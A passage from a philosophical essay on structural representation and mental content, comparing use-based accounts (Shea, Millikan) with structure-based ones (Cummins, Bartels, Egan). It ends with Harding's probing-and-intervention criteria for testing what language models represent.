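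Facchin replies that scrambling cannot remove one kind of structure, temporal order. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order. If it goes from "cold" to "hot" to "mild" instead, the furnace does the wrong thing. Any working indicator must share this temporal order with what it indicates, so Facchin concludes that every system guided by an indicator exploits a structural correspondence.

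The furnace responds only to the strip's present state and never compares it with an earlier one, so condition (i) fails, even though the temporal order cannot break down while each state goes on indicating its temperature. The room stays warm because the strip is in the right state at each moment, and the temporal match is only a consequence of this. Facchin does not think that a set of indicators must form one structural representation, so he can agree with Shea about the vervets.

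In reply, Shea concedes that an exploited relation usually carries correlational information. When one place cell activates another, for example, the two places are more likely to be close. But a relation between vehicles can carry information that a system uses without representing a relation between the things the vehicles stand for. Suppose the firing rates of two neurons represent the directions in which the two eyes point. The brain uses the difference between the rates to judge how far away an object is, because the eyes turn inwards to look at something close. That difference represents the object's distance, not a relation between the two eye directions, so it is not a structural representation.

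The added place cell also counts against the objection, since it represents a location without correlating with one. Shea argues that even a whole structure could be useful without carrying any correlational information. Neural activity sometimes falls into repeating cycles by itself. A cycle with ten stages might happen to match ten stages in the yearly life of a plant, and a brain could come to use the short intervals in the cycle to calculate the longer intervals between the plant's stages. This accidental match would explain why the calculations came out right.

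Both examples are invented, so they show only that structure and correlation can diverge, not that they often do. Someone who favours indicators could also say that the brain's use of the cycle does depend on the plant once learning has kept the cycle because it fits the plant. But the cycle fitted the plant before learning kept it, and learning could keep it only because of that fit.

### Artiga's doubt about the concept

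Artiga thinks the two sides of this dispute have often been talking about different things. He distinguishes five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the one before.

| Definition | What it requires | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correspondence explains how the system uses its vehicles | The cricket's on–off cell |
| 2 | The match between relations also explains success | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
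| 3 | Some component is sensitive to the relation between vehicles | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to one object |
| 4 | The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect's comparison of a stored view with the present one |
| 5 | The system can use the structure offline | The rat's place cells |

Artiga thinks critics who say that indicators are structural representations are right about the first definition. Shea's account is the third. The bee's learned link doesn't meet it because nothing in the bee need respond to the strength of the link, even though the link works better when yellow flowers do produce nectar. With neurons that fire in step, one neuron might respond to roundness and another to yellow. According to one hypothesis about vision, their firing together signals that the same object is both round and yellow, and other neurons detect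 the timing.

Artiga challenges the claim that structural representations are clear cases of representation *because* they exploit a correspondence. He argues that the first two definitions are too weak to support this claim because they admit very simple mechanisms. With the stricter ones, he suspects that the added features, rather than the correspondence, make the cases clear. A rat that plans a route through places where it is not present seems to represent them, but this may be because it is thinking about absent things rather than because it uses a structure. He also doubts that the added features belong together. A body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so even an indicator can work offline.

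The second doubt is a good reason not to build offline use or complex mathematics into the definition, and Shea does neither. The first has less force against him, because sensitivity to V is part of using a correspondence, not an extra feature he adds. Artiga also says he is not discussing theories of content. Even if planning for absent places is what makes the rat's map a clear case of representation, the match between co-activation and distance could still be what makes it about distance.

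## How success at a task selects a target, and what it leaves undecided

Shea holds that a rat's place cells map distances because their correspondence with distance explains why the rat succeeds. But a rat that crosses an arena to food moves its legs, warms the floor, reaches a corner, eats, and survives another day. We have to decide which of these outcomes counts as success before we can say which correspondence explains it.

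### Which outcomes count

One of the two conditions on Shea's task functions is that the system must produce the outcome *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions that could have prevented it. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder meets this condition. It copes with the wind, gets past the collar meant to keep squirrels out, and starts again from the ground if it falls. A ball that shook itself constantly would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it does not count because nothing it detects affects what it does.

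The other condition is that selection, learning or survival has *stabilized* the outcome, so that producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. Training stabilizes an artificial network's correct outputs by keeping connection weights that produce them and replacing those that do not. The outcome must contribute directly to the explanation. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it keeps reaching for grapes, but only getting the grape does so directly. Deliberate design can stand in for stabilization, although Shea sets it aside when he explains where content first comes from, since a designer's intentions already have content.

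Shea uses a thought experiment to show why history matters. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together, by chance, a machine that runs along the bench and always stops at one point. A random fault then makes it stop at a different point. Nothing about the machine settles whether it has failed to reach its goal or succeeded in reaching a new one. But if there was a power source at the original point and the machine had already recharged there, stopping there is part of the reason it is still running, and stopping elsewhere is a failure. Shea accepts the consequence that the machine's states represent nothing when it first comes into existence. His account then has a standard of error that does not depend on how well the states currently fit the world.

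### Why the best match can be the wrong target

Shea argues that a model can be about one thing even if it matches another more accurately. He supposes that, while a rat was learning its way around, co-activation between its place cells matched differences in light level more accurately than it matched distances. Distance would still be the target. The rat gets its food sooner because its route is short, and differences in light don't shorten a route. They could help explain the rat's success only because light levels vary with place in that arena. The match with light would therefore be mediated, like the railway states' match with altitude.

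Accuracy has a smaller role in Shea's theory. Once we know that distance figures directly in the explanation, we can ask which scale for converting co-activation into distance was most accurate on the occasions that stabilized the behaviour. That scale still isn't necessarily the right one, because the correspondence has to explain how successful the rat actually was. If the rat took nearly the shortest route, a map that was nearly right is enough to explain its success.

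Prey animals are a more familiar example of a state that closely matches something other than its target. They often run from a noise when no predator is near, so whatever state makes them run correlates much more reliably with noises than with predators. But the rare occasions when a predator was present stabilized the behaviour, and running helped on those occasions because the state was linked to predators.

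### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have long used the frog's fly-catching cells to test theories of content. In the simplified version that Shea adopts, each cell in an array triggers a tongue strike at a particular place. A small black pellet on a wire can make a cell fire in the same way as a passing fly. The table lists several things that the cell's firing might represent as being at that place, with Shea's verdict on each.

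| Candidate | Can it be the content? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of light on the retina | No | It explains the catch only because such patterns go with flies |
| Small black thing | No | Being small and black does not feed a frog |
| Something that promotes fitness | No | This restates the benefit without explaining it |
| Fly or black pellet | No | Arbitrary combinations are poor causes |
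| Fly, with normal gravity | No | Causal explanations leave out background conditions |
| Fly somewhere nearby | No | Each cell sends the tongue to its own place |
| Anything worth eating | No | The frog has other mechanisms for other prey |
| Fly | Yes | Catching flies explains why the mechanism survived |
| Flying nutritious object | Yes | It explains this equally well |

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog represents "fly" or "small black thing" if the two always coincided throughout the frog's history. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can still have different effects. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, and its colour made no difference. This is a good reply to Fodor, but it does not fully settle the content. Being a fly and being a flying nutritious object explain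 the frog's survival equally well, so Shea concludes that the content is indeterminate between them. It is also indeterminate whether "fly" covers only the insects that biologists call flies or other flying invertebrates too.

Karen Neander thinks this kind of account is wrong about the frog. She ties content to what an animal can discriminate, so on her view a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake, because the mechanism in its eye has worked properly. Shea objects that her view cannot explain why a toad does badly when it moves to a place full of small black moving things that are not flies. If its states mean only "small black thing", they are all true there, yet the toad catches no food. Neander draws on research into how toads recognise prey, but an explanation of how an animal detects something can leave open what it has detected. Shea's objection seems right if we attribute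 content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails.

### Changing the match and watching the success rate

Shea offers a rough test for finding the relevant correspondence. We consider how the system's chances of success would change if one correspondence became more or less accurate while everything else stayed fixed. The correspondence whose accuracy makes the most difference is a good candidate for the content.

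Suppose that one of the internal states of the machine on the workbench correctly tracks the machine's position 95 per cent of the time, and that the bench gets darker from one end to the other. If the state tracked position every time, the machine would reach the power source more often. Making the state track brightness more closely would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position. For the rat, the same test favours distance over light, because a closer match with light levels would improve its routes only to the extent that light correlates with place.

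Shea also applies the test to an experiment that Constantinescu and colleagues published in 2016. People learned a set of bird silhouettes that differed in leg length and neck length. Their performance at morphing one bird into another showed that they had grasped how the birds varied along both dimensions. According to Shea, distances between their patterns of brain activity matched distances between the birds in this two-dimensional space.

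He compares three correspondences. A more accurate match with similarity in both neck and leg length would help people most in reaching the target bird with as little adjustment as possible. A more accurate match with leg length alone would help less. Suppose, to make up an example, that the starting bird and the target have equally long legs but the target's neck is four centimetres longer. A perfect map of leg length would put the two birds at the same point, so it wouldn't show what to change. A better match with the overall size of the image would make almost no difference, and might make people worse at the task.

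These are predictions about what would happen if the match changed. The experiment found a correlation between brain activity and the birds, but Shea does not report that anyone changed how well the two matched. The task's requirements make the ranking plausible, but the recordings do not establish it.

The test can also fail to decide between two targets. John Kruschke's 1992 network ALCOVE learns to sort objects into two categories, and Shea imagines that it puts each object into box A or box B. Each unit in the middle layer learns to respond to one particular object, and the output units then choose the box. If the network mistakes one object for another that also belongs in box A, it still chooses the right box. So matching a unit more closely to its object would improve the sorting exactly as much as matching it more closely to the object's category. Shea decides between the two by looking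 at how the network works. It first identifies the object and then assigns the category, and an explanation that gave both layers the same content would leave out a step.

Shea also restricts the test to natural properties, the kind that can appear in a causal explanation, to keep out artificial candidates. The machine on the bench would do better still if its state correlated with the combined condition of being at a certain position *and* having no faults anywhere in the system, but nobody would say the state represents that. So the test compares properties that someone has already judged reasonable, and cannot produce the list of candidates by itself.

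### Five stops on a ring

As with the parents in the music class, success can select the right relation in the right domain without showing which vehicle stands for which thing. An invented tram line lets us count the possibilities that remain open. The line is a ring with five evenly spaced stops. Clockwise, they are Ash, Beech, Hazel, Larch and Oak. The tram's controller has five states, s1 to s5, which it cycles through in order.

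If each state must have its own stop, there are five choices for s1, four for s2, and so on, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 maps. If neighbouring states must also go with neighbouring stops, s1 can still go with any of the five stops, but s2 must go with one of the two stops beside s1's. Those two choices determine the stops for the other three states, so only 5 × 2 = 10 of the 120 maps preserve the ring. Five run clockwise and five run anticlockwise.

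Now suppose the tram delivers parcels labelled "two stops clockwise from here". Before each delivery, the controller enters one of its states at random and marks the state two steps ahead. It then moves the tram one stop clockwise each time it passes to the next state, and halts when it reaches the marked state. The deliveries succeed because one step through the states corresponds to one stop clockwise. The five anticlockwise maps are therefore wrong, which leaves the other five.

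The deliveries are consistent with all five maps. If s1 stands for Ash, then s3 stands for Hazel, two stops clockwise. If s1 stands for Hazel, then s3 stands for Oak, also two stops clockwise. The controller does exactly the same thing and succeeds for the same reason on all five maps, so watching more deliveries would not narrow them down.

| Requirement | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Each state has its own stop | 120 |
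| Neighbouring states go with neighbouring stops | 10 |
| The next state goes with the next stop clockwise | 5 |
| One state goes with a known stop | 1 |

Narrowing the five maps to one requires a link between a state and a stop. Suppose we replace the random start with a sensor that switches on s1 whenever the tram is at Ash. This fixes the stop for s1, and the order of the ring fixes the rest. An action that succeeds at only one stop can also provide this link. Suppose the only charger is at Larch, and the controller never resets its state and lowers a charging arm whenever it is in s4. If the tram keeps running, the match between s4 and Larch explains why it still has power.

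The relation and the link to a particular stop both matter. If we knew that s1 stood for Ash but knew only that neighbouring states went with neighbouring stops, two maps would remain, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The rat's map has links to particular places, because most of its cells correlate with places. Where there are no such links, Shea proposes comparing how accurate the correspondence would be if the vehicles stood for different things. This works if the structure is irregular. If the gaps between stops were all different and the timing of the states matched them, moving every state on to the next stop would make the correspondence less accurate. On an evenly spaced ring, all five maps are equally accurate.

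A system's use of a relation can therefore fix what the relation represents without fixing what each vehicle stands for. In the tram with no links, the step from s2 to s3 represents that one stop is the next one clockwise from another, but nothing determines which two stops these are. One could avoid this indeterminacy by saying that only the steps between states represent anything. That seems a fair description of a controller that only has to count stops. But showing that s1 represents Ash takes evidence about s1 and Ash in particular, beyond evidence that the controller uses the ring.

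### How much indeterminacy is harmless

Shea accepts that success will often leave several contents possible. For the rat, the candidates include slightly different scales for converting co-activation into distance. The cells may also represent absolute locations, locations relative to landmarks, or locations relative to one another. A rat that takes the shorter of two routes needs only to get their relative lengths right, so that choice gives no reason to say that its map also represents absolute distances. Shea also leaves open whether the cells pick out places the way a name like "London" does or the way the word "here" does, and he thinks the question may not make sense for a system this simple.

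He argues in defence that the remaining alternatives differ too finely to matter to the system. The state that guides the machine on the bench could represent the location of a power source or the location of somewhere worth reaching. These could in principle be different places, but the power source is the only place worth reaching for as long as the machine operates, so the difference never affects whether it succeeds or fails.

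He also expects indeterminacy to shrink as systems get more complicated, because the contents of the parts have to fit together. One of his examples is a brain system that judges coloured, moving dots by colour in some trials and by motion in others. One part of it could represent either that most of the dots are red or that red is the densest colour overall. Another part, which registers what the current trial is about, could represent that the reward depends either on the colour of most dots or on the densest colour. Of the four possible combinations, only the two in which the parts agree explain the system's choices well.

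The defence works well for the frog. Flies and flying nutritious objects are nearly always the same things, so a biologist who picks the wrong one will hardly ever make a wrong prediction. Slightly different scales for distance also nearly agree. The defence works less well for the tram without links, because the five maps each assign a different stop to any given state and agree only about the order. We can explain the deliveries without choosing between the maps, but a claim about what any one state represents would be unfounded.

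In a review of Shea's book, Frances Egan argues that his account gets determinate content only by relying on pragmatic considerations, so the choice of content depends partly on the explainer's purposes. If so, it is not the naturalistic account Shea intended. Egan does not think this is a disaster, because she thinks cognitive scientists could in principle explain behaviour without content, which is only a useful aid. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a defence of content's role in explanation, takes her to mean that scientists attribute content partly to bring out the wider significance of their research. Egan still holds a view of this kind, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her 2025 book as combining a pragmatic view of content with realism about the vehicles.

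Shea answers this sort of charge in his book. On his theory, content depends on causal explanations, which he takes to describe dependencies that exist whatever anyone's interests are. If causal explanation did turn out to depend on interests, he says, the same would be true in every other science. That is enough to defend the cases where he excludes a candidate. For example, food keeps frogs alive and its colour does not, regardless of anyone's interests. But it would not defend a choice among candidates that explain success equally well, such as the five maps of the tram line. A researcher who settled on one of those would be choosing for convenience, but Shea's theory does not require a choice.

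### Rupert's doubt about explaining success

All of this assumes that success is what representations explain. In *Content without Function*, Robert Rupert (2021) argues that cognitive scientists mainly try to explain departures from the *null hypothesis* rather than success. The null hypothesis is the assumption that two things they measure are unrelated. On that assumption, the text of a page someone has read will not correlate with what they write when asked about it later. But people who know the language write answers that correlate strongly with the text, and cognitive scientists model the processes responsible. A parent may call the result a success or a failure, but Rupert thinks this matters no more to the science than the badness of hurricanes matters to meteorology.

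He supports this with examples of behaviour that is hard to describe as success or failure. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when they list pieces of furniture. People throw broken can-openers across the room in frustration. People with Cotard's syndrome believe that they are dead. Cognitive scientists will probably mention representations when they explain such behaviour, but it is unclear what would count as success in these cases.

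Rupert considers two ways to rescue Shea's view. One is to count behaviour as successful when it serves the person's goals. But goals have content, so they cannot help explain where content comes from. Biological goals such as finding food avoid this circularity, but Rupert doesn't see how they could account for the doodles on his notebook cover, let alone a person's refusal to eat. The other way is to say that brain processes compute mathematical functions, which have correct outputs by definition. Rupert replies that, at least in more complex kinds of thought, much of the brain's processing is too noisy and improvised to compute a definite function.

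In a 2022 reply, Shea suspects that Rupert is right that much of cognitive science does not explicitly set out to explain success and failure. But he insists that explaining behaviour is a central concern.

A stronger reply separates what gives a state its content from what the state later helps to explain. The states involved in recognising "stamp" and writing "lamp" could have got their contents when the person learned to read and write, since people clearly succeed and fail at those tasks. The experiment would then detect a side effect of states that already have content. Rupert anticipates a reply like this. He points out that Shea treats two states as the same kind of symbol only if the system processes them in the same way, and he doubts that unusual or pathological processing would qualify. This doubt has some force for Cotard's syndrome but less for the word experiment, where the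 effect presumably comes from the ordinary processing of words. Shea also leaves beliefs and conscious states out of his theory, which would exclude the delusion, but Rupert thinks cognitive scientists have no reason to draw the line there.

Rupert would rather treat the relations between a state and the world as variables and ask how much of the variation in behaviour each one accounts for. For example, the strength of the past link between a state and Pat's presence might help predict whether someone greets Pat now. Rupert notes that Shea's test already suggests this approach.

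His version would still select some of the same targets. The train controller in the earlier example sends the train to the station that a passenger has asked for, so where the train ends up correlates with the request. The match between the controller's states and the order of the stations explains this correlation, but their match with the order of five dates does not. His version would therefore select the stations over the dates without mentioning success.

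Error is harder to account for. If the states put Birch on the wrong side of Cedar, requests and arrivals will correlate less strongly, but to call that a mistake we need some fact about what the states are supposed to match. For Shea, that fact is the history that stabilized the train's arrivals. Rupert allows that causal explanations of stabilization could ground content in roughly the way Shea describes. If they do, he can keep this standard of error while denying that cognitive science is about success.

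## Accounts on which structure has content before it is used

Shea and Rupert can both use a system's history to set the standard by which one of its states is wrong. The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks this standard is only half of what an error requires. On his view, an error is a mismatch between what a system is trying to represent and what its internal state does represent. Use determines what the system is trying to represent, but the state's structure alone determines what it does represent, whether or not anything has ever used it.

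### Targets, contents and errors

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains the distinction with a chess program near the end of a game. To evaluate a series of moves, the program must represent the position they would lead to. It builds a table of which piece is on which square, but the table represents a different position, a stalemate. The program therefore rejects the moves and concedes a draw.

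Cummins calls the position after the moves the *target*, because the function of building the table at that point was to represent that position. The position the table shows is its *content*. His "target" is narrower than the one used so far, since it belongs to a single use of a state. His "content" differs too, because the table by itself is neither true nor false. Only applying it to the position after the moves makes a claim, and that claim is false.

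A representation's target depends on the mechanism that produces it. A program might have one variable for the current position and another for the position after a series of moves. The target of a table stored in either variable is whatever that variable is for, so the same table can be correct in one and an error in the other. Cummins describes animals in the same way. Pavlov's dog forms a representation of food when it hears a bell. This is not an error if the mechanism's function is to represent what the dog expects next, but it is if the function is to represent the current sound.

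A statement can be true without being correct in this sense. People recognise letters more easily in words or pronounceable non-words than alone. If an exam asks for the best description of this effect, a student who mentions only words gives a true but incorrect answer.

Cummins also distinguishes the target from what the system would have to find in order to win. He takes the target to be what the system's design assumes it will find when it looks up a representation. A program might do well, for example, because it rejected a move whose consequences it had misrepresented.

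Cummins takes content to be a matter of isomorphism. Millikan (2021) reports in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that, on this view, a representation equally represents everything to which it is isomorphic. Suppose a publisher prints a street map with no names on it, and two towns, Newton and Overton, have exactly the same street plan. On Cummins's view, the map represents both street plans even while it lies unused in a drawer. Its target is whichever town a visitor uses it to get around.

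If Overton moves its only bridge from the north end of town to the south, the map no longer represents Overton's streets. Visitors can still apply the map to those streets, and then it is wrong, though it is still correct when someone applies it to Newton. This answers the objection that a structure could never misrepresent anything if it represented only what it fits.

Cummins does not expect structure to settle what a model is about on a given occasion. Millikan reads him as saying that a structure can match many things without being about any of them, and that it is about whatever the system "intends" it to match. He explains this intention by function, possibly much as her own theory does. The five states in the train's controller would therefore represent the stations, the dates and the cities equally, but the controller's function would make the stations their target. Cummins and the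 use theorists largely agree on the choice between domains.

### The case against use theories

A use theory, as Cummins defines it, identifies a state's content with its target on the occasions when the system uses the state correctly. The theory then has to say which uses are correct without mentioning content. In the chapter *More about Error* and the one after it, Cummins argues that no use theory succeeds.

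Cummins argues mainly against conceptual role semantics, the view that a state's meaning is the role it plays in a system's inferences and other processing. If the content of the chess table is just what the program would do with it, the content cannot explain why the program conceded a draw, because conceding a draw is one of the things it would do. Cummins compares this to a chemical theory in which an element's valence is only shorthand for which elements it bonds with and in what proportions. Valence in that sense couldn't explain why oxygen bonds with two hydrogen atoms.

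Errors also disappear. Suppose a calculator adds 19, 18 and 25. The units come to 22, so it should write 2 and carry 20, but it carries 10 and gives 52 instead of 62. We can say that it misrepresented the carry, or that it correctly computed some other function for which 52 is the right answer. Cummins admits that neither description is much better than the other in such a simple case. But the difference matters when someone reasons well from bad information. A misinformed Sherlock Holmes will name the wrong culprit even though his reasoning is flawless. Good planners can likewise botch a wedding because they have distorted memories of their parents. A theory that treats this as bad planning will struggle to explain why their plans work well whenever their relatives' personalities don't matter.

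These arguments are effective against conceptual role semantics. They are weaker against Millikan and Shea, who count towards a state's content only the uses that explain why a mechanism survived or a behaviour became stable, so other uses can be mistakes.

One of Cummins's separate arguments against this kind of theory is that greater accuracy does not always make a representation more useful. A trout whose jumping routine already compensates for refraction would do worse if it represented the true positions of insects above the water. A trout that treats every small black particle as an insect does well if enough of the particles are insects. A field mouse may be better off with a fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow, accurate one. Cummins concludes that the mouse's false alarms were among the uses that helped the system spread, and that we therefore cannot tell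 which uses were correct from their usefulness.

But he says in a footnote that a mouse that mistakes a crow for a hawk loses time and energy. False alarms were therefore a drawback of the fast system, and Shea can say that the mouse's state represents hawks for the same reason that other prey animals' states represent predators rather than noises.

Cummins's argument from *forced errors* is harder to answer. A system cannot avoid these errors because its scheme of representation has no correct option. For example, Kant's position, as Cummins describes it, implies that human vision can construct only Euclidean images. Physical space is not Euclidean, so every visual representation of space would be slightly wrong. A theory that defines content by correct uses would have none to draw on, and Cummins thinks it would imply that the images have non-Euclidean content.

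Shea can avoid this conclusion because he requires only an approximate match. A Euclidean image that is nearly right about the distances in a room could still explain why people reach the door, and its small deviations would count as errors. He would have more trouble with a system that treated 80 degrees Fahrenheit as twice as hot as 40, when it is only about 8 per cent hotter on an absolute scale. Such a poor match could hardly explain any success, so on his account the system might not represent ratios of temperature at all. Cummins can call treating 80 degrees as twice as hot an error, if ratios are the target.

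Cummins also thinks that use theories reverse the order of explanation. A cognitive map helps an animal because it matches the space around it, not the other way round. But a use theorist can agree with this. Past success only selects the match between a rat's co-activations and distances, out of many others, as the one that fixes content. Since past success didn't create the match, the match can explain success on a new occasion. In the same way, a key's shape explains why it opens a door today, even if its owner kept it only because it opened that door before.

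Cummins anticipates this reply. He says that if the match alone explains the rat's success, then a theory that also requires a history of selection for representation makes being a representation irrelevant to the explanation. But his own theory has a similar problem, because it implies that the rat's cells also represent everything else they match, most of which has nothing to do with finding food. So the fact that the cells represent something does not explain the rat's success unless we add that this thing is the target, and function determines the target.

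Coelho Mollo objects in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation* that if a structure has many contents, only some will be relevant to the task, and picking those out presupposes what a theory of content should explain. He notes that Cummins accepts that a structure has many contents and relies on a function-based theory of targets to keep his explanations informative.

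### Millikan's objection that a structure needs a reading

Even if we know a state's target, we may not be able to tell from its structure whether the state matches it. Millikan points out that a table in a chess program could represent any position on a suitable reading. Suppose a table puts the king in row 3 and the knight in row 4. If we read row 3 as the fourth row of the board and row 4 as the third, the same table shows the two pieces with their rows swapped. Whether the program has made an error depends on which reading is right.

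Millikan holds that the right reading is the one that selection or learning has designed the consumer to use. Cummins would find this hard to accept, because it would make content depend on use. Yet he often refers to a system's "representational scheme", and he defines a forced error as one that the scheme makes unavoidable. Millikan argues that such a scheme is a particular way of setting up correspondences that the system is designed to use.

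She also finds it peculiar that Cummins allows a representation to be correct even when it is upside down for its user, who then goes wrong. This is reasonable for a paper map, because mapmakers and other users have established which way up it goes, so we can tell a bad map from a good one held upside down. An internal state has no outside readers to establish this, so its right way up must depend on how something in the system reads it. Millikan seems right about this, since a structure can fit a target before anything uses it, but only relative to a reading, which the structure alone does not provide.

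### Content that nothing can use yet

In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), Cummins and his colleagues also argue that structure can have content before it is used. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently exploit. They argue that cognitive science needs such content and that teleosemantic theories cannot allow it.

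Cummins's 1996 book describes figures that Galileo drew in which one side stood for time and another for velocity, so that the area stood for distance. A body that moves at 4 metres per second for 3 seconds gives a rectangle with an area of 12, and it travels 12 metres. A body that speeds up evenly from rest to 4 metres per second in the same time gives a right triangle with an area of 6, and it travels 6 metres. If the body speeds up unevenly, the triangle's sloping side becomes a curve. The area still represents the distance, but according to Cummins, there was no way to compare that area with others using the standard geometry of the day.

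This is a good example of content that someone could not yet use, but it doesn't show that the content came from structure alone. Galileo had already decided what the sides stood for and had used the areas of rectangles and triangles. A use theorist could extend the same rule to the curved figure, much as the rule for bee dances covers an angle at which no bee has danced.

A relation that nothing has used yet is a better test. Suppose a rat uses its place cells only to recognise the spots where a lever delivers food. The cells for neighbouring places already activate one another, but nothing in the rat responds to these co-activations. Later the rat starts to plan routes, and it picks short ones almost immediately. If we had scrambled the co-activations beforehand, the rat would have taken much longer to learn to do this.

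Cummins would say that the cells represented distances all along and that the rat learned to exploit them. He distinguishes this kind of learning from acquiring a richer scheme of representation and from reasoning better. The distinction matters in psychology, where, according to Cummins, followers of Jean Piaget think that first graders get arithmetic word problems wrong because they cannot represent the problems properly, while their opponents blame mistakes in processing. He thinks a use theory would have to treat this disagreement as a confusion about what the children's representations mean.

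On Shea's account, the rat's co-activations were at first only potentially exploitable, and their match with distance determined their content only once it explained the rat's success. Both accounts can explain why the rat learns quickly, since on both the match existed beforehand. They also predict the same result from scrambling the cells, so that experiment would not decide between them.

Cummins's description has the advantage of not changing when the rat starts planning. It also lets psychologists say simply that a child has a representation but cannot use it. Shea can say almost the same thing, that the correspondence exists but the child's processing does not yet respond to it. Shea's account better explains why the match with distance deserves attention. Before the rat planned any routes, its cells' co-activations might have matched differences in light just as well, and Cummins would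 have to say that they represented these too. Nothing the rat did depended on either match. So the cells already represented distance only in a sense in which they also represented many other things.

### Combining structure with a mechanism

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, also treats content and target as independent, but he claims less for structure. He says that a homomorphism makes something only a *potential* representation, and that an intentional or causal mechanism determines its actual target.

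This helps Bartels answer a familiar objection to structural accounts, that matching is not enough for representation. A map matches itself perfectly but is not about itself. In the simplest cases, a town also matches its map as well as the map matches the town, but the town is not about the map. Bartels can reply that the match alone creates only the potential for representation. The mechanism that picks the target can also pick one that the structure does not fit, so misrepresentation is possible.

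Scientists supply an intentional mechanism when they decide to use an equation for a pendulum and not for an electric circuit with the same structure. Nobody makes such a decision about a rat's place cells, so a causal mechanism has to fix their target. We can read Millikan's and Shea's theories as proposals about what that mechanism is. Bartels's view is therefore compatible with a use-based account of targets, although he uses "content" for what structure provides before the mechanism fixes a target.

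Paweł Gładziejewski combines the same elements but starts from action. Some philosophers hold that a state represents something because it guides what an animal does. Gładziejewski argues for a *two-factor view*, on which a representation must both guide action and correspond to what it represents. Suppose a reflex makes a rat turn left at every junction, and turning left happens to lead to food. The reflex guides the rat well, but nothing in it stands for the layout of the maze. The slotted card in Cummins's car also controls every turn, but through bends that match those in the track.

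The two-factor view fits the comparison with maps better than Cummins's theory does. Artiga credits Cummins, among others, with the argument that if the brain uses some mechanism the way people use maps, the mechanism is a representation too. People find their way with a map by exploiting its match with the area. The comparison therefore supports counting a structure as a representation when something uses it in that way, but it has little bearing on structures that nothing uses.

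### Egan's mathematical content

Frances Egan also attributes to internal states a kind of content that does not depend on the animal's surroundings, but this content is mathematical. *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses David Marr's theory of how the brain begins to process an image. In that theory, one mechanism takes the light intensity at each point and computes a function that helps locate sharp changes in brightness. Egan argues that this function makes the mechanism the kind it is. If light behaved differently, the mechanism would still compute the same function, even if the result no longer helped anyone see.

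Egan's other example is reaching for an object. In one model, the brain works out where the hand and the object are, and subtracts the hand's location from the object's to get the movement it needs. If the hand is 30 cm to the right of some reference point and 10 cm ahead of it, and a cup is 70 cm to the right and 40 cm ahead, the hand must move 40 cm to the right and 30 cm forwards. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure. If the ship is 3 km east and 1 km north of its home port, and the treasure is 7 km east and 4 km north, the course is 4 km east and 3 km north.

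Egan holds that the mathematical function is essential to the explanation, while talk of edges or cups is an interpreter's *gloss*. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability the theory is meant to explain, such as seeing or grasping. Egan wants to keep such talk because scientists describe these abilities in terms of what people see and reach for. She thinks Noam Chomsky wants to drop it altogether.

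Egan accepts that mappings are easy to find, and this is a problem for mathematical content too. The calculator that carried 10 could be adding badly or computing another function well. Coelho Mollo suggests that what a mechanism is for should determine what it computes, before we ask what it represents. If so, something like use still enters Egan's account, but it selects the computation rather than what the mechanism represents in the world.

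Much of the evidence that would support Shea's choice of target would not count against Egan. Suppose researchers disrupt the correspondence between distances and the co-activation of a rat's cells, and the rat then takes longer routes. Shea would take this as evidence that the cells represent distance. Egan could say that the cells compute a certain function, which leads to short routes only in surroundings where co-activation corresponds to distance. She would accept that short routes depend on this correspondence, but she would not use it to identify the mechanism.

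Comparing different mechanisms could tell us more. Suppose some animals plan routes by a signal that spreads out from the goal, while in others the network settles on a route by itself, and both kinds plan badly whenever co-activation stops matching distance. A description in terms of distance would then cover both kinds, although they compute different functions. Egan could reply that the gloss is useful for exactly this purpose. But the generalisation would hold regardless of anyone's interests, which would make it harder to treat talk of distance as only an interpreter's aid.

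Egan's view would gain support if researchers with different purposes assigned different targets to the same states and could predict the effects of interventions equally well with each assignment. The tram with no link to a particular stop is one such case, since nothing it does favours any of the five maps. Where interventions leave only one candidate, Shea would call the remaining relation part of the content, while Egan could still call it a fact about the mechanism's surroundings. Further interventions on the same system would not settle that disagreement.

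## Finding the relations between activations that later layers use

On Shea's account, a correspondence can fix content only if the system's processing responds to the relation between its internal states. In an artificial network, researchers can test this directly by intervening on the activations. These experiments can show which relations between activations affect the output, but not what those relations correspond to in the world.

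### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes a way to test claims about what language models represent. On her proposal, a network's activations represent a property of its input if they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

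Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and we suspect that the activations at some layer represent whether the subject is singular or plural. We can test whether the activations contain this information by training a probe on some sentences and trying it on others. To test whether later layers use it, we change the activations so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, then let the later layers run. If those layers were using the information, the model should now give about equal probability to "waves" and "wave".

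The output has to get worse in the expected way. A model might put 99 per cent of its probability on "is" before the intervention and 99 per cent on "was" after it. That could be a worse answer, but only the tense has changed, so it is no evidence that the model was using information about grammatical number.

Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so removing what one probe reads may leave intact what the later layers read. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and requires the intervention to work against every accurate probe that the later layers might plausibly resemble. She suggests, for example, that such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary. The intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Otherwise, removing the subject's grammatical number might also disrupt the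 model's analysis of the sentence, and we might attribute the effect to the wrong change.

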